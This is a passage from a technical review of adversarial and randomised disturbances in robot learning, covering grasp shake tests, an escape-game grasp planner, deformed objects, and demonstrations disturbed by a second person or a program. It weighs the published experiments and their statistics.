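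According to the abstract, the loss of accuracy outweighs the gain in robustness by an order of magnitude. The paper's figures better fit a comparison it makes elsewhere, between that loss and the modest improvements from newer methods. In one gesture network of standard size, ordinary accuracy fell from 93.5 to 68.6 percent, while accuracy under attack rose from 2.3 to 77.0 percent. This was still a bad trade, because the robot needed about 90 percent accuracy to work acceptably. The largest network, trained with the most advanced method, lost no accuracy. It scored 88.9 percent on ordinary images and 89.7 percent under attack, compared with 85.9 and 20.8 percent after ordinary training. Smaller networks with ordinary training still did best on undisturbed images, at about 94 percent.

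### Altered images and physical pushes

These results do not carry over directly to grasping. Lechner's attacks change the network's input, not the physical scene. A picture of a stop gesture still means stop after the attack alters its pixels, so the attack adds no information about the task, and the network has to ignore differences it might otherwise have used. In grasping, a push can make a gripped object fall, so the outcome shows which grips are loose.

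The grasping experiments fit this explanation. Success without disturbances rose on average, both on Baxter in 2016 and with human adversaries in 2019. But those learners had more room to improve than Lechner's robot, which completed every scenario after ordinary training. As the success rate of ordinary grasping approaches 100 percent, an adversary can improve it less, and any loss of performance will be easier to see.

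The type of attack can't be the whole explanation either. Zhang and colleagues altered sensor readings as well as motor commands, and their humanoid followed speed commands slightly better on undisturbed ground than one trained with random disturbances. Lee and Lee used only physical forces, with mixed results. With the two linked poles undisturbed, training with their restrained adversary led to a cost about 30 times lower than ordinary training did. With the single pole, the cost was three times higher, although the training runs varied so much that this could be chance.

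### Variety without an opponent

Adversarial training may help simply because it gives the learner more varied practice. Domain randomisation also provides variety, by randomly varying properties of the simulated world, such as the mass and friction that Vinitsky and colleagues varied, or camera positions and pushes. A robot that has coped with thousands of slightly different simulated worlds may also cope with the real one.

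The best-known example is OpenAI's robot hand from *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019). It was trained entirely in simulation, where it accumulated roughly 13,000 years of practice on the cube. The program started with a single simulated world and widened the range of a property, such as friction, whenever the hand did well at the edge of the current range. It narrowed the range if the hand did badly there. This matched the difficulty to the hand's ability, as Huang and colleagues' adversary does, but without training an opponent.

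Akkaya and colleagues measured the benefit on a simpler task, turning a block to a series of up to 50 target orientations. In ten trials on the real hand, a policy trained with fixed, hand-chosen ranges reached 2.7 targets on average. A policy trained for the same time with expanding ranges averaged 13.3, although the two scored about the same in simulation. The longest-trained policy averaged 32.

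Akkaya and colleagues cite Pinto's two adversarial papers but replaced the trained opponent with a network whose weights were drawn at random for each episode. The network altered the hand's commands and pushed the object, but it wasn't trained to make the hand fail. Because it responded to the same situation in the same way throughout an episode, its pushes need not cancel out as pure noise does. The learner couldn't adapt to one opponent because the network changed with each episode.

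Random disturbances are still common in training robot hands. *Dex4D* (2026) gives the object a random push every four seconds, and *Learning In-Hand Object Reaching to General 6D Poses* (2026) adds disturbances at random moments. *Mana* (2026), on using tools with moving parts, calls varied forces "essential". *In-Hand Manipulation of Articulated Tools with Dexterous Robot Hands with Sim-to-Real Transfer* (2025) lets the random force drift from its previous value, so it can build up in one direction. It reports better resistance to disturbance.

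Varying the training simulations also helps generalist policies. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) studied vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements. Models trained on unvaried simulations did poorly on real robots. Varying the camera position and table height helped more than varying the lighting and background.

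### Chosen against random disturbances

To show that an adversary improves training, an experiment has to compare the adversary's disturbances with random ones, using the same force limits, amount of data and test for both learners. The force limits must cover how long a push may last, because harder or longer pushes provide a different kind of practice. The data count must include the attempts that train the adversary and any earlier training. The test should preferably resemble neither kind of training. Two recent comparisons meet some of these conditions.

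| | Zhang and colleagues: humanoid | Lee and Lee: pendulums |
|---|---|---|
| Force limit | Same types and limits of disturbance | Adversary limited to 2.5 or 5 units; random force unlimited, with a standard deviation of 3 |
| Amount of data | Adversarial training continued from a pretrained policy; no totals for comparison | 100,000 steps for every method |
| Test | Real terrain, and attacks in simulation | Constant force, and changed masses |

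The humanoid results favour adversarial training. In 20 attempts each on slopes, stairs, gravel, sand and grass, the robot trained with random disturbances succeeded 64 times out of 100 and the adversarially trained one 90 times. The gap between these two policies is too large to be due to chance, but extra training might explain part of it. In simulation, the learned attacks brought down the randomly trained robot every time, while the adversarially trained one succeeded in about 96 percent of tests. Zhang and colleagues do not specify whether those attacks came from a new adversary, so the 96 percent may be partly due to the robot having trained against the same one.

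For the two linked poles, random pushes worked better than a plain RARL adversary when the test force was 2 units or less. The restrained adversary worked better than both. At a force of 2, its learner's average cost was 0.62, compared with 2.54 after training on random pushes. For the single pole, training on random pushes was worse than training with no disturbance, with costs of 41 and 29 respectively under the largest test force.

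The random pushes were at a disadvantage in this test because Lee and Lee drew a new force at every step, so the pushes largely cancelled out, as they did on Jian and colleagues' claw. The adversary could push in one direction throughout, and the test force was also constant. A random force that drifts, or that stays the same for a whole episode, would have been a stronger baseline. The comparison therefore shows that a restrained adversary beats random forces redrawn at every step, but not that the pushes have to target the learner's weaknesses.

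In grasping, the nearest comparison is in *Adversarial Game-Theoretic Algorithm for Dexterous Grasp Synthesis* (2025), which presents a method for planning grasps. The method held objects better with an opponent than without one at every force tested, but the version without an opponent did not use random forces instead.

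## Shake tests and escaping objects in grasp planning

An adversary can also be useful when no network is learning from it. A program that plans grasps can decide which ones to keep by trying to break each one. Several of the largest collections of simulated grasps come from a simple test of this kind, in which the simulator closes a gripper on an object, shakes it and records whether the object is still in place. The shake is the same for every grasp, so it is not yet an adversary, but the test is stricter than the force-sensor check of 2015.

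### A shake from a script

*6-DOF GraspNet* (2019) trained a network that can approach objects from any side, using simulated grasps that had survived a predefined shaking motion. *ACRONYM* (Eppner, Mousavian and Fox, 2020) then labelled 17.7 million grasps, 2,000 for each of 8,872 objects. For each grasp, the simulator closes a two-fingered gripper until it reaches a set force, moves it up and down along its direction of approach, then rotates it about a line parallel to the fingers' sliding direction. The grasp counts as good if both fingers still touch the object afterwards, as they did in about 59 percent of cases.

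Eppner and colleagues left gravity out of the shake test so that a grasp's label would not depend on the object's orientation. In a check with gravity, 91 percent of the grasps that had survived the shake also held, and 93 percent of the grasps that held had survived the shake.

Some evidence suggests that such grasps work on real robots. In *A Billion Ways to Grasp*, Eppner, Mousavian and Fox (2019) shook about a billion simulated grasps of 21 household objects, which took 100 graphics processors a month and a half. They tried 25 of the successful grasps on a real arm and 22 held, consistent with a true success rate of 70 to 96 percent. All 25 came from grasps whose close neighbours had also tended to survive the shaking, so the sample favoured grasps that still work when the gripper is slightly misplaced.

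*GraspGen* (Murali, Sundaralingam and colleagues, 2025) used the same kind of shake in a different simulator to label grasps for two two-fingered grippers. The labels for a third gripper, a suction cup, come from a mechanical model. The full dataset contains 53 million grasps.

Murali and colleagues also used the shake in a way that resembles hard-example mining. Their system has one network that proposes grasps and another that scores them. They used the proposing network to generate about 2,000 grasps for each of some 7,000 objects, tested them all with the shake in simulation, and trained the scoring network on the results. These grasps included typical mistakes of the proposing network, such as a finger slightly overlapping the object, which were missing from the original collection. The scoring network judged grasps better after this training than after training on the original collection.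 The grasps tested therefore reflected the model's weaknesses, although the shake itself never changed.

### What a fixed shake misses

Both movements in the ACRONYM script accelerate the object at right angles to the line between the fingers, never along it, where a hard enough push could force a finger back. Every object also has a friction coefficient of 1.0 and a uniform density of 150 kg per cubic metre, 15 percent that of water. A simulated hammer therefore balances at its geometric centre. A grip there may pass the test, but a real hammer held at the same point would tip toward its steel head.

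Baxter's learned adversary could at least search its 15 shakes for the one that loosened a particular kind of grip. A scripted shake test gives a network no training signal to avoid grasps that fail only in ways the script doesn't test.

A shake test run only at the friction assumed in planning can pass grasps that would fail at lower friction. In *FIRMGrasp*, Enwerem, Baras and Belta (2026) planned grasps for multi-fingered hands assuming a friction coefficient of 0.7, then shook the simulated objects in six directions. Among 153 grasps with above-average epsilon scores for their object, about 94 percent held at a friction coefficient of 0.7, 64 percent at 0.4 and 38 percent at 0.2.

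Epsilon was little help in telling these grasps apart. In 53 percent of cases, it ranked a grasp that survived on slippery surfaces above one that failed, the same figure that Goins and colleagues found in 2014. A version of epsilon that allows for uncertain friction reached 63 percent. Even a version that knew the exact friction reached only 64 percent, so the outcome must have depended mostly on factors that epsilon does not measure.

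Researchers also disagree on how much force a shake test should apply. *GenDexGrasp* (2022) accelerates the object at 0.5 metres per second squared, about 5 percent of gravity, for one second in each of six directions, and fails the grasp if the object moves more than 2 cm. *DexGraspNet* (2022) applies full gravity in each of the six directions. *EquiDexFlow* (2026) uses a version of the *GenDexGrasp* test with a friction coefficient of 10, so a fingertip pressing with 1 newton can resist a sideways pull of up to 10 newtons. It keeps that test for comparison with earlier results and adds a lift with gravity and a sideways disturbance.

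The choice of simulator can determine the result of a shake test. *GS-Playground* (2026) reports a test in which a simulated arm gripped a cube, a ball or a bottle and shook it violently. The arm kept hold of the object in all 90 trials with the developers' own physics engine and in none of 90 with a standard setting of MuJoCo.

A shake may also remove fewer bad grasps than the pass rate suggests. Enwerem and colleagues replayed 641 planned grasps at the assumed friction. In 339, the hand never made proper contact, and the shake dislodged the object in only 23 of the other 302. Most failures among the 790 grasps in *Real-Time Force Regulation for Whole-Hand Dexterous Grasping* (2026) likewise came while the hand was settling on the object, and few came during the pushes. When *RFW-W* (2026) combined stronger changes of mass, friction and position after the lift, success fell by only 1.0 to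 5.9 percentage points, depending on the hand. Either nearly all the grasps that form properly are firm, or these tests are too gentle to expose the loose ones.

One experiment on a real robot suggests that a pass-or-fail shake test is too coarse. *2D and 3D Grasp Planners for the GET Asymmetrical Gripper* (2026) compares planners by lifting objects, swinging the arm back and forth, turning the gripper by 90° and swinging again. The best planner lifted the object in 100 percent of attempts and kept hold of it through the shake in 95 percent. The figures for the runner-up were 95 and 90 percent. The experimenters then pressed on the objects with a force gauge until the objects turned in the grip, counting dropped objects as zero. This took an average of 3.20 newtons for the planner that did best in the shake test and 3.95 for the runner-up.

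### An object that looks for a way out

*Adversarial Game-Theoretic Algorithm for Dexterous Grasp Synthesis*, which Chen and colleagues first posted in November 2025, replaces the script with an opponent that searches for the weakness of each grasp. The planner needs no training. For each new object, two optimisation routines play a short game, and the resulting hand position is the planned grasp.

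One player sets the hand's joints, written x. The other moves the object by a small displacement δ and tries to get it out of the hand. Both rely on a measure of clearance, φ(x, δ), which the program computes from the distances between points on the hand and points on the object. It is positive if there is a gap between the hand and the displaced object, zero if they just touch and negative if they overlap. Chen and colleagues call a grasp firm if the hand touches the object without cutting into it and any small motion of the object would make the two collide:

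φ(x, 0) = 0, and φ(x, δ) < 0 for every small δ other than 0

This is a demand on shape alone. Force closure, by contrast, lets friction do part of the work.

The player who controls the object looks for the largest move that does not run into the hand:

maximise ‖δ‖² subject to φ(x, δ) ≥ 0

The player who controls the hand solves

minimise J(x) subject to φ(x, δ) ≤ 0 and φ(x, 0) ≥ 0

J(x) grows with the square of each fingertip's distance from the object, so minimising it brings the fingertips to the surface. The first constraint makes the hand block the escape just found for the object. The second keeps the fingers from overlapping the object where it lies. The joints must also stay within their limits, and the fingers must not collide.

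The players take turns, and each makes its best reply to the other's last move. The game ends when the largest possible escape is almost zero, when it stops changing from one round to the next, or after ten rounds. If the escape has shrunk to zero, the grasp is firm.

This can go wrong, for example, when a hand with two flat fingers has to hold a 20 cm bar that may move by up to 5 cm.

| Round | The hand's move | The bar's reply |
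|---|---|---|
| 1 | Closes on the two long sides | Slides 5 cm to the right |
| 2 | Puts one finger just past the right end | Slides 5 cm to the left |
| 3 | Moves that finger just past the left end | Slides 5 cm to the right |

From here, the moves in rounds 2 and 3 repeat. Chen and colleagues observed the same cycle with a rectangular object that switched between a left and a right position. A hand with more fingers could block both ends, but the rules require it to block only the latest escape. Wu and colleagues dealt with a similar problem in training by keeping old opponents. A planner could likewise require the hand to block every escape found so far.

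A real gripper could easily hold the bar. If each finger presses with 20 newtons and the friction coefficient is 0.5, friction can resist a pull of 20 newtons along the bar, and a 300-gram bar weighs only about 3 newtons. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that ignoring friction can make their grasps overly conservative, and that hammers, large boxes and cylindrical cans are often impossible to enclose completely. The geometric game can also overrate a grasp. Because it treats fingers as immovable, a grasp can count as firm even if a modest push would overpower the finger motors.

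### Results of the escape game

Chen and colleagues tested the planner in simulation on 58 objects and three hands, with 100 trials for each object and hand, 17,400 in all. They used the gentle test from *GenDexGrasp*, which pushes the object in six directions for one second each. An unheld object would move 25 cm during each push, and the limit was 2 cm. The table compares the planner's success rate with that of D(R,O), a planner that learns from examples.

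| Hand | Escape game | D(R,O) |
|---|---|---|
| Barrett, three fingers | 76.59 | 78.93 |
| Allegro, four fingers | 75.74 | 70.47 |
| ShadowHand, five fingers | 75.02 | 55.41 |
| Average | 75.78 | 68.27 |

The game's advantage grew with the number of fingers. D(R,O) had trained on 48 of the 58 objects, which should have favoured it.

Chen and colleagues also removed the object's player, so the hand only had to bring its fingertips to the surface without collisions. The average gain from the game is 27.40 percent in the abstract but 25.56 percent in the results section. These are percentage points, since Chen and colleagues also describe the gap between 78.93 and 76.59 in the comparison with D(R,O) as 2.34 percent. By the abstract's figure, the game raised success from about 48 to about 76 percent, a relative increase of more than half.

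The gain is too large to be chance, but the version without an opponent was a weak baseline because it did not reward a secure hold. A stronger baseline would have required the hand to block the same six small movements for every object. The test pushes were also scripted, so no opponent searched for the weakest direction of the finished grasps. However, Chen and colleagues raised the force on the ShadowHand from 0.5 to 7.5 newtons per kilogram, about three quarters of the object's weight, and the game still outperformed the baseline throughout that range.

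The real LEAP Hand and ShadowHand each made ten attempts to grasp each of four objects: a tuna can, a drill, a tomato can and a mustard bottle. An attempt succeeded if the hand held the object for three seconds. The LEAP Hand succeeded in 35 of 40 attempts (87.5 percent) and the ShadowHand in 34 of 40 (85.0 percent). With so few attempts, the true rate could be anywhere from 74 to 95 percent for the LEAP Hand and from 71 to 93 percent for the ShadowHand. Nobody pulled on the objects or tested another planner for comparison, so these trials show that the grasps work on real hardware but not that the game made them more secure.

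The planner takes about a second or less per grasp on a laptop. In one simulation, it adjusted the ShadowHand once a second while the object changed from a water bottle into a cylinder, a computer mouse, a Rubik's cube and an apple, and the hand never lost its hold. The planner failed on a pitcher because its search improves a grasp only in small steps, so the hand got stuck near its starting position instead of reaching the handle.

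*IORA* (2026), which plans ways to immobilise irregular objects, combines geometry with a physical test. Because a geometrically valid grasp may still be unstable, it replays each candidate in simulation and discards those that shift or turn too far under a constant push in any of six directions.

### Objects reshaped to make a grasp fail

An adversary can also change an object's shape instead of moving it. *AdvGrasp* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2025) starts with an object and a grasp that lifts it in simulation, then deforms the object until the grasp works badly. The program searches for a shape that lowers two scores. One is the weight the grasp can support per unit of finger force, which falls when the centre of mass moves away from the fingers. The other is epsilon, which falls when the surface under the fingertips tilts. A penalty for rough surfaces keeps the new shape close to the original.

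They attacked 20 objects, with ten two-finger grasps and five three-finger grasps for each. The table gives averages over the 20 objects, calculated from their results.

| Measure | Two fingers: original | Two fingers: deformed | Three fingers: original | Three fingers: deformed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest grip force that lifts 1 kg (newtons) | 19.8 | 26.1 | 11.8 | 19.9 |
| Largest mass lifted (kg) | 3.6 | 3.1 | 5.8 | 3.1 |
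| Largest push withstood (newtons) | 32.8 | 21.6 | 43.0 | 27.4 |

The attack reduced the push a grasp could withstand by about a third, but not on every object. After the deformation, two-finger grasps withstood stronger pushes on three of the 20 objects, and three-finger grasps did so on four. The limit for a marker pen rose from 15 to 40 newtons. The program lowers calculated scores such as epsilon, which may not match the push a grasp can withstand.

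For a physical test, Wang and colleagues 3D-printed the original and deformed shapes of two of the objects, a lotion bottle and a soup can, and filled each print with lead balls until it weighed 1 kg. A two-fingered gripper lifted both originals and dropped both deformed versions at the same grip force. They report one grasp per object and no success rates.

The gripper could not choose a new grasp for the deformed object. The experiment therefore shows that a small change of shape can spoil a particular grasp, which matters when a robot misjudges what it sees, but it does not show that the deformed object is hard to hold. In 2019, researchers had designed objects that are hard to grasp from any angle, but Wang and colleagues consider such deformations unrealistic and too conspicuous.

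Wang and colleagues did not use the failures to improve a grasper, and left defences to future work. But they found that PointNetGPD, a network that evaluates grasps from the shape near the fingers, failed to classify many of the spoiled grasps as bad, although the simulator did. Retraining the network on those cases would have been a promising way to turn the attack into a training signal.

Difficult objects are already available for such training. *Grasp Learning* (2022), a survey, describes a set of 13 "adversarial" shapes that any laboratory can print, and a larger set of 2,331 generated shapes that range from easy to hard. In *Dex-Net 3.0* (2017), a suction-gripper network trained only on simulated grasps of the adversarial objects picked up the real ones significantly more often than a network trained on a broad mixture that included them. Both networks had trained on the shapes in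 the test, so the result provides little evidence about hard objects that neither had seen.

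## Disturbing the task while people demonstrate it

Most generalist policies learn by imitation. People steer a robot through a task by remote control (teleoperation) while a computer records the camera images, the instruction and every movement. A network then learns to output the recorded movement when given the recorded images and instruction. This procedure, called behaviour cloning, uses no reward or success label. The adversary in the earlier grasping games worked by making the success label stricter, so it can't be used here, but an adversary can still disturb the task while a person demonstrates it.

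### What clean demonstrations leave out

Skilled demonstrators rarely miss a grasp, so their recordings seldom show what to do with an empty gripper or an object that has rolled away. A robot will get into such situations because it never copies people perfectly. According to *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010), a single mistake can lead the learner to observations that were not in the expert's demonstrations, where it is likely to make more mistakes, so the errors compound.

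Suppose a policy moves ten times a second and has a 1 percent chance at each step of drifting into a situation its training didn't cover. If it can never recover, it will get through a 30-second task without drifting only about 5 percent of the time.

One remedy is to let the policy make mistakes and have people correct them. DAgger, the method from the 2010 paper, runs the current policy and asks an expert for the right action in the situations the policy reaches. In *RaC* (2025), a person takes over when the robot fails, steers the gripper back to a region it often occupied in the original demonstrations, and then tries the step again. These corrections address real weaknesses, but they are specific to one policy's mistakes, and rare mistakes may take many attempts to appear.

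In *DART*, Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2017) left the person in control and added random errors to the commands, so the person had to keep correcting the robot. They first trained a policy on a few clean demonstrations and measured how its actions differed from the person's. They then added noise with the same pattern as these differences, scaled up to the error they expected from the final policy. Four people used this method to teach a robot to push objects aside in a cupboard until it had a clear path to a mustard bottle. After 40 demonstrations, the first ten of them clean, the robot succeeded in 79 percent of tests, compared with 49 percent when all the demonstrations were clean. It succeeded in 72 percent when the noise setting was doubled, perhaps because the robot had become too hard to steer. A separate motion planner carried out the grasp, which did not count towards success.

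### A second person at the table

Noise in the commands only makes the robot's hand wander, but a second person can move the object or change the task. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2025) did this in *Adversarial Data Collection*, where one person teleoperated a robot to put fruit on a plate and another acted as the adversary. When the gripper came within 15 cm of the fruit, the adversary pushed or turned the fruit so that the teleoperator had to find a new grasp. The adversary could also move the plate before the fruit reached it, or name a different plate once the robot was holding the fruit.

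The teleoperator continued from the new situation without restarting, so a single recording could contain several approaches. Sometimes the disturbance made the teleoperator miss and try again, and these retries stayed in the data. The trained robot later also tried again when its gripper closed on nothing.

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned π0 separately on disturbed and ordinary demonstrations.

| | Ordinary | Disturbed |
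|---|---|---|
| Episodes | 120 | 80 |
| Frames | 90,000 | 96,000 |
| Recording time per episode | 25 seconds | 40 seconds |
| Labelling time per episode | 10 seconds | 15 seconds |
| Position of the fruit | Near the centre of the table | Across the table |
| Height of the table | Fixed | Varied |

Huang and colleagues calculate that each kind of data took about 46 milliseconds of work per frame, counting only one person. If the adversary has to be present for the whole recording, the figure for the disturbed data rises to about 79 milliseconds, 70 percent more than for the ordinary data. They reply that the adversary needs less skill than the teleoperator and acts only now and then.

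The researchers tried each task ten times. When someone moved the fruit or the plate during the trial, the model trained on disturbed data had an average success rate of 0.88 over six tests, while the ordinary model scored 0.0 in all six. Changes to the instruction caused more trouble, especially while the gripper was closing, because the robot then had to stop and choose a new target.

The next table gives success rates for models trained on different amounts of data. Its disturbed tests include both moved objects and changed instructions.

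| Training data | Undisturbed: pick | Undisturbed: place | Disturbed: pick | Disturbed: place | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ordinary data | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| About 20% of disturbed data | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| 50% of disturbed data | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| All disturbed data | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.89 |

A fifth of the disturbed data is about 16 episodes, or 11 minutes of recording, compared with 50 minutes for the ordinary data. The scores are rough, since in another comparison the model trained on all the disturbed data succeeded in every undisturbed trial at the same table height, while the scores here are 0.90 and 0.88. But a gap as large as 0.88 to 0.0 cannot be due to chance.

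### Disturbance or variety

The gap may still have little to do with the adversary. Huang and colleagues also tested both models without disturbance. At the standard table height, the ordinary model picked up the fruit in all ten trials when it lay near the centre of the table, and in none when it lay elsewhere. In the tests with moving objects, the fruit could start anywhere on the table, so the ordinary model would probably have failed even if nobody had touched anything. Its score of 0.0 is therefore very weak evidence of how well it responds to a moved object.

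The same problem affects the comparison of 0.65 with 0.24. The ordinary model scored 0.50 on undisturbed picking because it always succeeded near the centre and always failed elsewhere. The model trained on a fifth of the disturbed data also scored 0.50 on that test, so its higher average came from placing and from the disturbed tests.

Table height also made a difference. Near the centre of the table, the ordinary model's picking rate fell from 1.0 to 0.5 and 0.3 at two other heights. The model trained on disturbed data, the only data that included different heights, scored 1.0 at all three.

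π0 chooses its movements from the current images and has no memory of earlier ones. To such a policy, a piece of fruit that someone has just moved looks much like a piece that was there from the start. The main thing a disturbance adds is an unusual position of the hand, already low and close to the table but beside the fruit instead of above it. Ordinary demonstrations seldom include that situation, however widely the fruit is scattered. To measure how much it matters, Huang and colleagues would have needed a third model, trained on ordinary demonstrations with the fruit all over the table and the table at several heights. They did not train one.

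Other evidence suggests that variety in the demonstrations matters a lot. In *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026), a policy trained on 50 human demonstrations coped much better with displaced objects than a policy refined by reinforcement learning. Training on 50 successful runs of the refined policy did not close the gap. The paper attributes this to the human demonstrations covering a wider range of situations and containing different habits of movement.

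Huang and colleagues' camera test also fits this explanation. With one camera's image blacked out, the model trained on disturbed data still succeeded in 55 percent of trials, while the ordinary model never succeeded. The adversary had never blocked a camera in this way, but moving the fruit had let the cameras record it from many more angles.

Even if the whole gain comes from variety, an adversary may be an efficient way to provide it, because each push creates a new arrangement without a restart. Huang and colleagues justify the method largely by how much variety fits into one recording. That is a reason to move objects often, but it does not require an opponent who looks for weaknesses.

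Huang and colleagues first tried disturbed demonstrations with ACT, a smaller imitation network, to pick up a transparent cup. They report better robustness but give no figures, and the gripper wavered when the cup's height changed. They suspect the model was too small to learn from so many different situations and inconsistent movements.

### Automatic disturbances in simulation

*HyperSim* replaces both people with software. A motion planner demonstrates the task in a simulator, with access to the exact position of every object. When the gripper gets close to the target, the program shifts the target by 2 to 20 cm along each of two axes and turns it to a random angle. The planner then computes a new approach. The program interrupts each trajectory at most three times, to keep the movements steady and the recordings reasonably short.

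The humanoid robot had to move an object, such as a red plug, from a deep bin to one beside it. The researchers trained π0 on simulated trajectories and 35 human demonstrations. When a person moved the object, the policy trained with disturbed simulations succeeded on its first attempt in 12 of 20 trials (60 percent), compared with 5 of 20 (25 percent) for the policy trained with plain ones. Equally good policies would produce a gap that large about 5 times in 100. The evidence is stronger for the approach alone. The gripper lined up with the object in 16 trials with the first policy and 6 with the second, a gap that chance would produce about 4 times in 1,000.

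The displacements in the disturbed simulations also spread the objects' positions and directions much more evenly than in the plain data, where the objects lay mostly near the centre of the workspace and pointed in a limited range of directions. When π0 was trained on simulated data alone and tested without disturbances, the disturbed simulations raised the rate of reaching the object from 45 to 75 percent. Much of the benefit therefore appeared even when there was no disturbance to recover from.

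The score of the policy trained on disturbed simulations and human demonstrations fell only from 65 to 60 percent when someone moved the object. The researchers do not report how the matching policy trained on plain simulations scored without the disturbance, so it is unclear how many of its 15 failures the disturbance caused.

### Troubling the demonstrator

In the grasping games, the adversary tried to disrupt the learner's own grasps. In *Adversarial Data Collection* and *HyperSim*, the adversary makes the task harder for a person or a planner to demonstrate, and the learner only receives the recording afterwards.

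| | Grasping games of 2016 and 2019 | Disturbed demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Target of the adversary | The learner's own grasp | A person's or planner's demonstration |
| Main time of attack | After the grasp | Before the grasp |
| Reward for the adversary | Higher when the object comes loose | None |
| What the learner trains on | Whether the grasp survived | The movements that got the task back on course |

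An adversary has no reason to look for a policy's weaknesses if it gains nothing from the policy's failures. The displacements in *HyperSim* are random, and Huang and colleagues' adversary also moved objects to random places when the gripper had not come close enough. These disturbances are more like OpenAI's random pushes than the shakes Baxter chose. However, the recordings do not depend on one policy, so engineers can reuse them to train the next one.

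The timing of the disturbance also limits what a demonstration can teach. If the fruit moves before the fingers close, the demonstration shows how to find it again but doesn't test whether the grip is firm. GraspARL had the same weakness.

The papers document a weaker link to the grasping games than the word "adversarial" suggests. *Adversarial Data Collection* cites a paper on imitation learning that Pinto co-wrote, but not the 2016 or 2019 grasping studies or *DART*. *HyperSim* cites none of those three studies, nor *Adversarial Data Collection*. The researchers may still have read the earlier work, but the reference lists don't support the idea that one method grew out of the other.

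### A larger test with two-armed robots

*Exploratory Midtraining for Robot Policies* (Kshitiz, Hu and colleagues, 2026) later used the two-person method to train π0.5, a newer version of π0, on tasks that need two arms. While the operator packed groceries or took LEGO bricks apart, the adversary put a packed item back on the table or rejoined two bricks. The only rule was that the operator had to be able to undo the damage. In simulation, a program played the adversary. For each task, the researchers collected about as many hours of disturbed demonstrations as ordinary ones.

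In 1,000 simulated trials each, the policy trained on disturbed data succeeded 69.7 percent of the time, and the policy trained on ordinary data succeeded 54.7 percent of the time. The next table gives successes in 20 attempts on real robots.

| Task | Ordinary data | Disturbed data |
|---|---|---|
| Taking apart one LEGO structure | 5 | 19 |
| Taking apart two LEGO structures | 2 | 6 |
| Packing groceries | 4 | 12 |
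| Folding trousers | 3 | 14 |
| Folding a T-shirt | 5 | 9 |

The gaps for the two LEGO structures and the T-shirt could be due to chance, but the other three are too large for that. These tests measured ordinary performance on difficult tasks, where robots run into trouble even when nobody disturbs them. In one simulated trial, the policy trained on ordinary data closed its gripper 23 times near a tuna can and never lifted it. The policy trained on disturbed data grasped the can with its left gripper, passed it to the right one and packed it.

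Disturbed data helped only in larger amounts. With 39 minutes of demonstrations, the policy trained on disturbed data succeeded in 6.0 percent of unfamiliar simulated tasks, compared with 16.5 percent for the one trained on ordinary data. At 1.3 hours, disturbed data gave the better results. At 2.6 hours, it did about as well as 5.2 hours of ordinary data. Huang and colleagues had reported a much larger reduction than this halving. Their fruit task was simpler, which may be why 11 minutes of recordings were so effective.

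Kshitiz and colleagues also counted the different moves in each data set, such as taking a cracker box from the large tray to the medium one, to see what the disturbances had added. In real packing, even when they counted only moves between object locations that appeared in both data sets, they found 121 different moves in the disturbed data and 72 in the ordinary data. The disturbed data therefore contained more ways of getting between situations, as well as more situations. The count is coarse because it ignores how an object lies within a tray.

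They argue that scattering the objects at the start would not provide these connections, but they did not train a policy on such data. They also leave open whether many more ordinary demonstrations would have had the same effect.

### Recording the recovery without the mistake

Recoveries are harder to imitate than smooth runs, because the right movement may depend on what the robot has just tried as well as on the current image. Kshitiz and colleagues therefore gave the policy a record of its last 120 movements. On long, unfamiliar tasks, this raised success from 41.6 to 57.6 percent when the policy was trained on disturbed demonstrations, but by only about 4 points when it was trained on ordinary ones.

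A recording of a recovery may also contain the mistake that made it necessary. Liufu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *RePO-VLA*, warn that a policy trained on the whole episode can learn the mistake as the first step of the correction. In their first stage of training, they cut everything before the correction and treat the rest as a new episode. Later they bring back the full recordings, with labels that mark the mistakes as poor behaviour. Recovery data and these labels together raised average success under disturbance from 20 to 75 percent, so the whole gain cannot be attributed to the data alone.

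Other projects keep mistakes out of the training data in similar ways. *ARSTAG* (2026) pushes a simulated arm off course or makes it miss, then keeps only the successful continuation. *HumanoidMimicGen* (2026) still adds noise as *DART* does. The simulated robot carries out the noisy movement, but the program stores the intended one. Mistakes in the data are less of a problem when a person moves the fruit, because the robot's earlier movements were right for the scene at the time.

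Some researchers mix in only a modest share of disturbed demonstrations. In *UniTacVLA* (2026), a model that also uses touch, the share is 20 percent. In the insertion tasks, someone turns the slot while the robot is inserting the part, so the disturbance comes after the grasp. The operator has to realign the part, but the recording includes no rating of the grip. *Imagining Recovery* (2026) instead fine-tunes π0.5 on 300 clean demonstrations and tries to correct the robot while it is running.

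### Choosing the disturbance

None of these comparisons separates the effect of chosen disturbances from that of random ones. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Robotic Data Inoculation*, though their network is not an adversary, because it is rewarded for completing the task. It adds small deviations to a teleoperator's commands and holds each one for half a second to give the person time to react. Li and colleagues expect the network's errors to resemble those of the final policy, because both learn from the same data and towards the same goal. Early in training, the network also makes many plain mistakes for the person to correct.

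They collected separate data sets with clean commands, with random noise and with learned deviations. They did this five times for two of the tasks and nine times for the cubes. They then trained a policy on each data set and tested it 20 times on a real robot. The table gives the average success rate after behaviour cloning, in percent.

| Task | Clean commands | Random noise | Learned deviations |
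|---|---|---|---|
| Feeding a cable through a tight hole | 37 | 48 | 66 |
| Balancing two cubes on a third | 38 | 40 | 50 |
| Pulling a key off a keyboard | 63 | 69 | 72 |

Learned deviations also beat random noise on all three tasks when the policies were trained on the recorded data by reinforcement learning. Results varied so much between data sets that no gap over random noise in the table is convincing on its own. The clearest gap was on the cubes with reinforcement learning, where learned deviations reached 59 percent and random noise 42 percent.

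The timing of people's corrections suggests a reason. In the cube task, nearly all failures happen when the robot sets the cubes down, and with learned deviations, people made most of their corrections at that stage. With random noise, they made many corrections after the robot had let go, when correcting it was of little use. This supports aiming disturbances at the difficult parts of a task. But Li and colleagues rewarded their network for success, so the result is not evidence for rewarding a disturber when the robot fails.

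## From training adversaries to red-teaming of generalist policies

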